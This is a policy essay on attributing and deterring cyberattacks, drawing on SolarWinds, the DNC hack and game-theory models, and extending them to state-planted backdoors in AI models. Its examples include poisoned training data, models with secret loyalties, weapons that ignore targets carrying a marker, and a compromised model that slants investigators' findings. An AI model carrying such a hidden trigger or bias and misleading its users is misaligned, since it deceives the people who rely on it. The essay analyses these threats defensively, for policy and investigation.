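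The formal accusation came 123 days after FireEye revealed the backdoor. The delay probably did defenders little harm, because CISA had told agencies on the first day what to disconnect. In the meantime, the US government went from saying that Russia was probably responsible to naming a specific Russian agency with high confidence. But Russia faced no penalty during those four months, and American leaders contradicted each other in December, when the secretary of state blamed Russia and President Trump suggested the next day that it might have been China. The investigation may not account for the whole delay, because a new president took office in January.

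Delay did more harm after the hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party. On 14 June 2016 CrowdStrike, which the DNC had hired, said that two groups tied to Russian intelligence had broken into the DNC's network. WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of the DNC's emails on 22 July. The Department of Homeland Security and ODNI did not announce until 7 October, 32 days before the election, that they were confident Russia's government had directed the theft. President Obama announced sanctions and expelled 35 Russian officials on 29 December, and on 6 January 2017 ODNI published its assessment that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election.

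For eleven weeks, voters reading the stolen emails relied mainly on statements from CrowdStrike and anonymous officials to learn who was behind the leak. The Congressional Research Service ranks both as less authoritative than an official statement. A persona called Guccifer 2.0 had claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker, which gave people who doubted CrowdStrike another explanation. Baliga and colleagues write that investigators initially attributed the hack to him, but CrowdStrike had blamed Russia the day before he appeared.

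The delay gave the intelligence agencies time to agree. It also reflected the administration's fears of seeming partisan and of undermining confidence in the election with its own warnings, as the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2020. Those fears were reasonable, but the penalties came after the vote, too late to influence it.

The two cases suggest that the harm from delay depends on what the victims need to know. Network administrators could disconnect Orion without knowing who had corrupted it, but voters needed to know who was leaking the emails to judge why. A coding model with a hidden flaw is more like the Orion case, while a model that secretly favours a foreign government in political advice is more like the email leaks. Even then, officials could warn users about the slant without saying who put it there.

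Attackers can benefit from delay too. Floyd observes that the victim's response time starts at detection, so an attacker who can no longer hide the operation can still gain time by hiding its role.

### When it pays to blame an attacker

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory to analyze when a victim should accuse an attacker. In its "blame game", player A, who is either vulnerable to blame or not, decides whether to attack player B, and B then decides whether to blame A. If A is vulnerable, blame hurts A and B gains an amount g. If A is not vulnerable, blame does it no harm and B loses an amount C, for example because B looks weak or A retaliates. If B stays silent, it loses an amount n, which might represent public anger at a government that does nothing.

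If B can't tell which kind of attacker it faces, it has to rely on its estimate, v, of the chance that A is vulnerable. Blaming A is worth vg − (1 − v)C on average, and silence is worth −n, so B should blame A when

v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

If B loses nothing by staying silent, this has the same form as the earlier threshold. With C at 4 and g at 1, it is again 80%. If public anger raises n to 1, the threshold falls to 60%, and if n is greater than 4, B should blame A however unlikely it is that A was responsible. Public anger can therefore make an accusation rational without any new evidence. Edwards and colleagues think that growing public pressure led the United States to blame Russia in October 2016, even though Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

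Using an analyst's probability of guilt as v would be a mistake, because v is the probability that blame would hurt the attacker. If A is 88% likely to be guilty, and a guilty A is 70% likely to be hurt by an accusation, the chance that A is guilty and would be hurt is only about 62%. The basic game also has no separate penalty for harming an innocent state, which is the mistake that matters most in a false flag.

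The game has several other results:

- An invulnerable attacker should always attack, however good the victim's attribution is.
- A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable should always blame it. If it knows that the attacker is invulnerable, it should blame it only if silence would cost more.
- A victim rarely deters attacks by improving its own attribution. It does better to reduce what the attacker gains or to increase what the attacker loses when exposed.
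- A large gap in attribution ability can be dangerous, because a state that expects to be a victim and can't tell whom to blame has little to lose by attacking first.
- A third party or an accident can start a conflict, since a state that receives undeserved blame may treat the accusation as an attack and respond.

A developer could reduce the attacker's gain by making backdoors less useful, for instance by having a second, unrelated model check all the code the first one writes. This would work against every suspect, including an invulnerable one.

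### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues analyse a game with one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets a chance to strike. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who did it, then decides whom to punish. The defender gains y from punishing the guilty party and loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one. Substituting these for G and C gives a threshold of 1 − y, so if y is 0.2 the defender again needs to be 80% sure.

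The game also includes how attackers respond to the defender's behaviour. If one state starts attacking more often, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others then face less risk and attack more often too. A country that concentrates on deterring its two worst enemies may therefore let everyone else attack while suspicion falls on those two.

Four kinds of improvement always strengthen deterrence in this game:

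- reducing false alarms
- detecting more attacks, if the defender always identifies the new culprits correctly
- detecting more attacks without changing how well the evidence identifies the culprit
- missing an attack entirely instead of detecting it but lacking the confidence to punish the real attacker

Detecting an attack that the defender can't attribute can leave the defender worse off, because it adds doubt about who is behind all similar attacks. Baliga and colleagues suggest that the United States would have been better off not detecting independent hackers if confusion with them made it unwilling to respond to real Iraqi attacks.

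Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the additional attacks are hard to attribute. In a hypothetical example, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of Israel's attacks, Israel strikes at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia strikes at 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer be more than two-thirds sure who attacked, so it never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

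The second is refining evidence that was already good enough to trigger retaliation. Suppose North Korea is the only suspect and the United States needs to be 50% sure of its guilt before retaliating. The American alarm goes off three times in four when there is an attack and one time in four when there isn't. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

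American analysts then learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in a quarter of attacks and always retaliate when they do. But an alarm without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so they retaliate after only a third of such alarms. North Korea's attack rate rises to 33%. Something similar could happen if investigators found a reliable signature of State A's poisoned datasets. A compromise without the signature would start to look like someone else's work, even if A usually left no signature.

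Developers have good reason to keep scanning for backdoors even if their scanners can't identify who planted them. A developer that finds a backdoor can withdraw the model and prevent most of the damage, which could easily outweigh some loss of deterrence. Such scanners seem to fit the Iranian example, since they add detections that nobody can attribute, but the game leaves out this benefit. In the game, the defender suffers the full loss from an attack whether or not it detects the attack, so detection is useful only for retaliation.

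The results also assume that attackers know how good the defender's attribution is. Baliga and colleagues expect the same effects if attackers know this only roughly, but accept that a secret improvement can only help the defender. Intelligence agencies keep many of their methods secret, which may make better attribution less likely to backfire in practice.

In the game, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender may use the mild weapon when it would otherwise have used the strong one. This is a reason not to rely too much on graduated small responses. But the game ends after one round of retaliation, so it leaves out the risk that the other side hits back, which is the main reason to prefer small responses.

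*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same researchers, offers practical advice that is easier to accept. It recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origins are clear and restraint when they aren't. The game's results also support announcing this policy in advance and directing threats at the states most likely to respond to them, which may not be the most hostile ones.

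### Why cyber incidents have rarely escalated

States have usually responded to cyberattacks with restraint. Edwards and colleagues list thefts from the US government and JP Morgan, as well as Iranian attacks on the United States, none of which led to public retaliation in kind. In 2019, Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with direct military force. Israel and Hamas were already fighting, so the hacking didn't start that conflict.

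Public opinion may contribute to this restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), found in survey experiments that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with comparable effects.

This record is reassuring, but it consists mostly of spying, theft and temporary disruption. States may have avoided escalation partly by choosing attacks that their victims could tolerate. The record is weaker evidence about attacks that a victim can't tolerate or whose extent it can't determine.

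A compromised coding model in a civilian agency would probably lead to the usual investigation, accusation and perhaps sanctions. The response to a compromised military model could be different. Banerjee and Aarne describe intelligence systems that consistently underestimate an enemy, and autonomous weapons that fail to engage targets carrying a particular visual marker. They report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, so a single widely used model could affect many systems.

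If commanders discovered such a backdoor during a crisis, they would not know what else the enemy had altered. They might fear that their defences would fail and that they had to strike while their other systems still worked. The analysts investigating the attack might also be using a compromised model. If that model were biased towards State A, its output could understate the evidence against A or suggest another culprit. Investigators should therefore work without the suspected model or any model derived from it.

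Escalation would be less likely if the backdoor had not been used, since it would have killed no one, and the victim can often switch the model off without acting inside another country. But there is no known case of a backdoored military model to test this against, so the history of ordinary hacking should be given less weight the closer a model is to weapons or early-warning systems.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

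Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They argue the major powers are already roughly in this position, because AI projects are easy to damage.

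An investigator who found altered training data might not know whether the operator had meant to give the model a secret loyalty or only to degrade it, since a clumsy attempt to degrade a model could produce something that looked like a secret loyalty. A government might also intend the compromise as a limited warning, while its rival believed it had found an attempt to take control of its weapons.

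Critics object that governments can't observe one another's projects well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a rival's real breakthrough or sabotage a project that was never close to one. Training runs also fail by accident, because of faulty chips, bad data and programming errors. Once both sides expect sabotage, such a failure can look like an attack.

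Suppose a developer has 50 serious training failures in a year, of which one is sabotage and the rest are accidents. If its investigators recognise sabotage 90% of the time and wrongly suspect it in 10% of accidents, they should expect about five false alarms for each real case. A government that retaliated after every alarm would usually be punishing someone for an accident, but ignoring every alarm would let its rivals sabotage models without fear of retaliation.

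Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear which kinds of sabotage they would respond to and how, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Both measures would limit the damage from a misunderstanding, but the developer would still need good records of its training to work out why a run had failed.

### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the system would cover incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks excluded controls on chip exports.

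Within a week both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, but the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the term probably doesn't limit the American version to more advanced systems. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

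In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the planned U.S.-China AI incident channel as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. A week later, the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

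Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other about incidents involving its own models. That would suit a government that had lost control of an AI agent. It is an awkward fit for a training-time compromise, in which the country reporting the incident may suspect the country receiving the report. Even so, the channel could usefully carry several kinds of message that accuse nobody:

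- a warning that a particular version of a model is unsafe, with a hash of its weights so that the other side can check whether it uses the same one
- a request that the other government have a company preserve its training records, server logs or customer accounts
- notice that an army is about to take some AI systems offline for repair, so that its rival doesn't mistake the sudden change for preparation for an attack
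- evidence that a third country or a private group may be responsible

Asking China to preserve records could also do damage, because if it had compromised the model, it would learn which ones to destroy. American investigators should collect whatever evidence they can reach before sending a request, and should leave the trigger and anything that might expose an informant out of it. They also shouldn't treat a denial as strong evidence, because a government would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty.

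Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Regular contact would help particularly with false alarms, since officials who had already exchanged several minor warnings would have some idea what a normal warning looks like. It would also show whether the people answering have any authority. An official who can't order a company to keep its logs can only pass the request on, and the logs may be gone by the time somebody acts.
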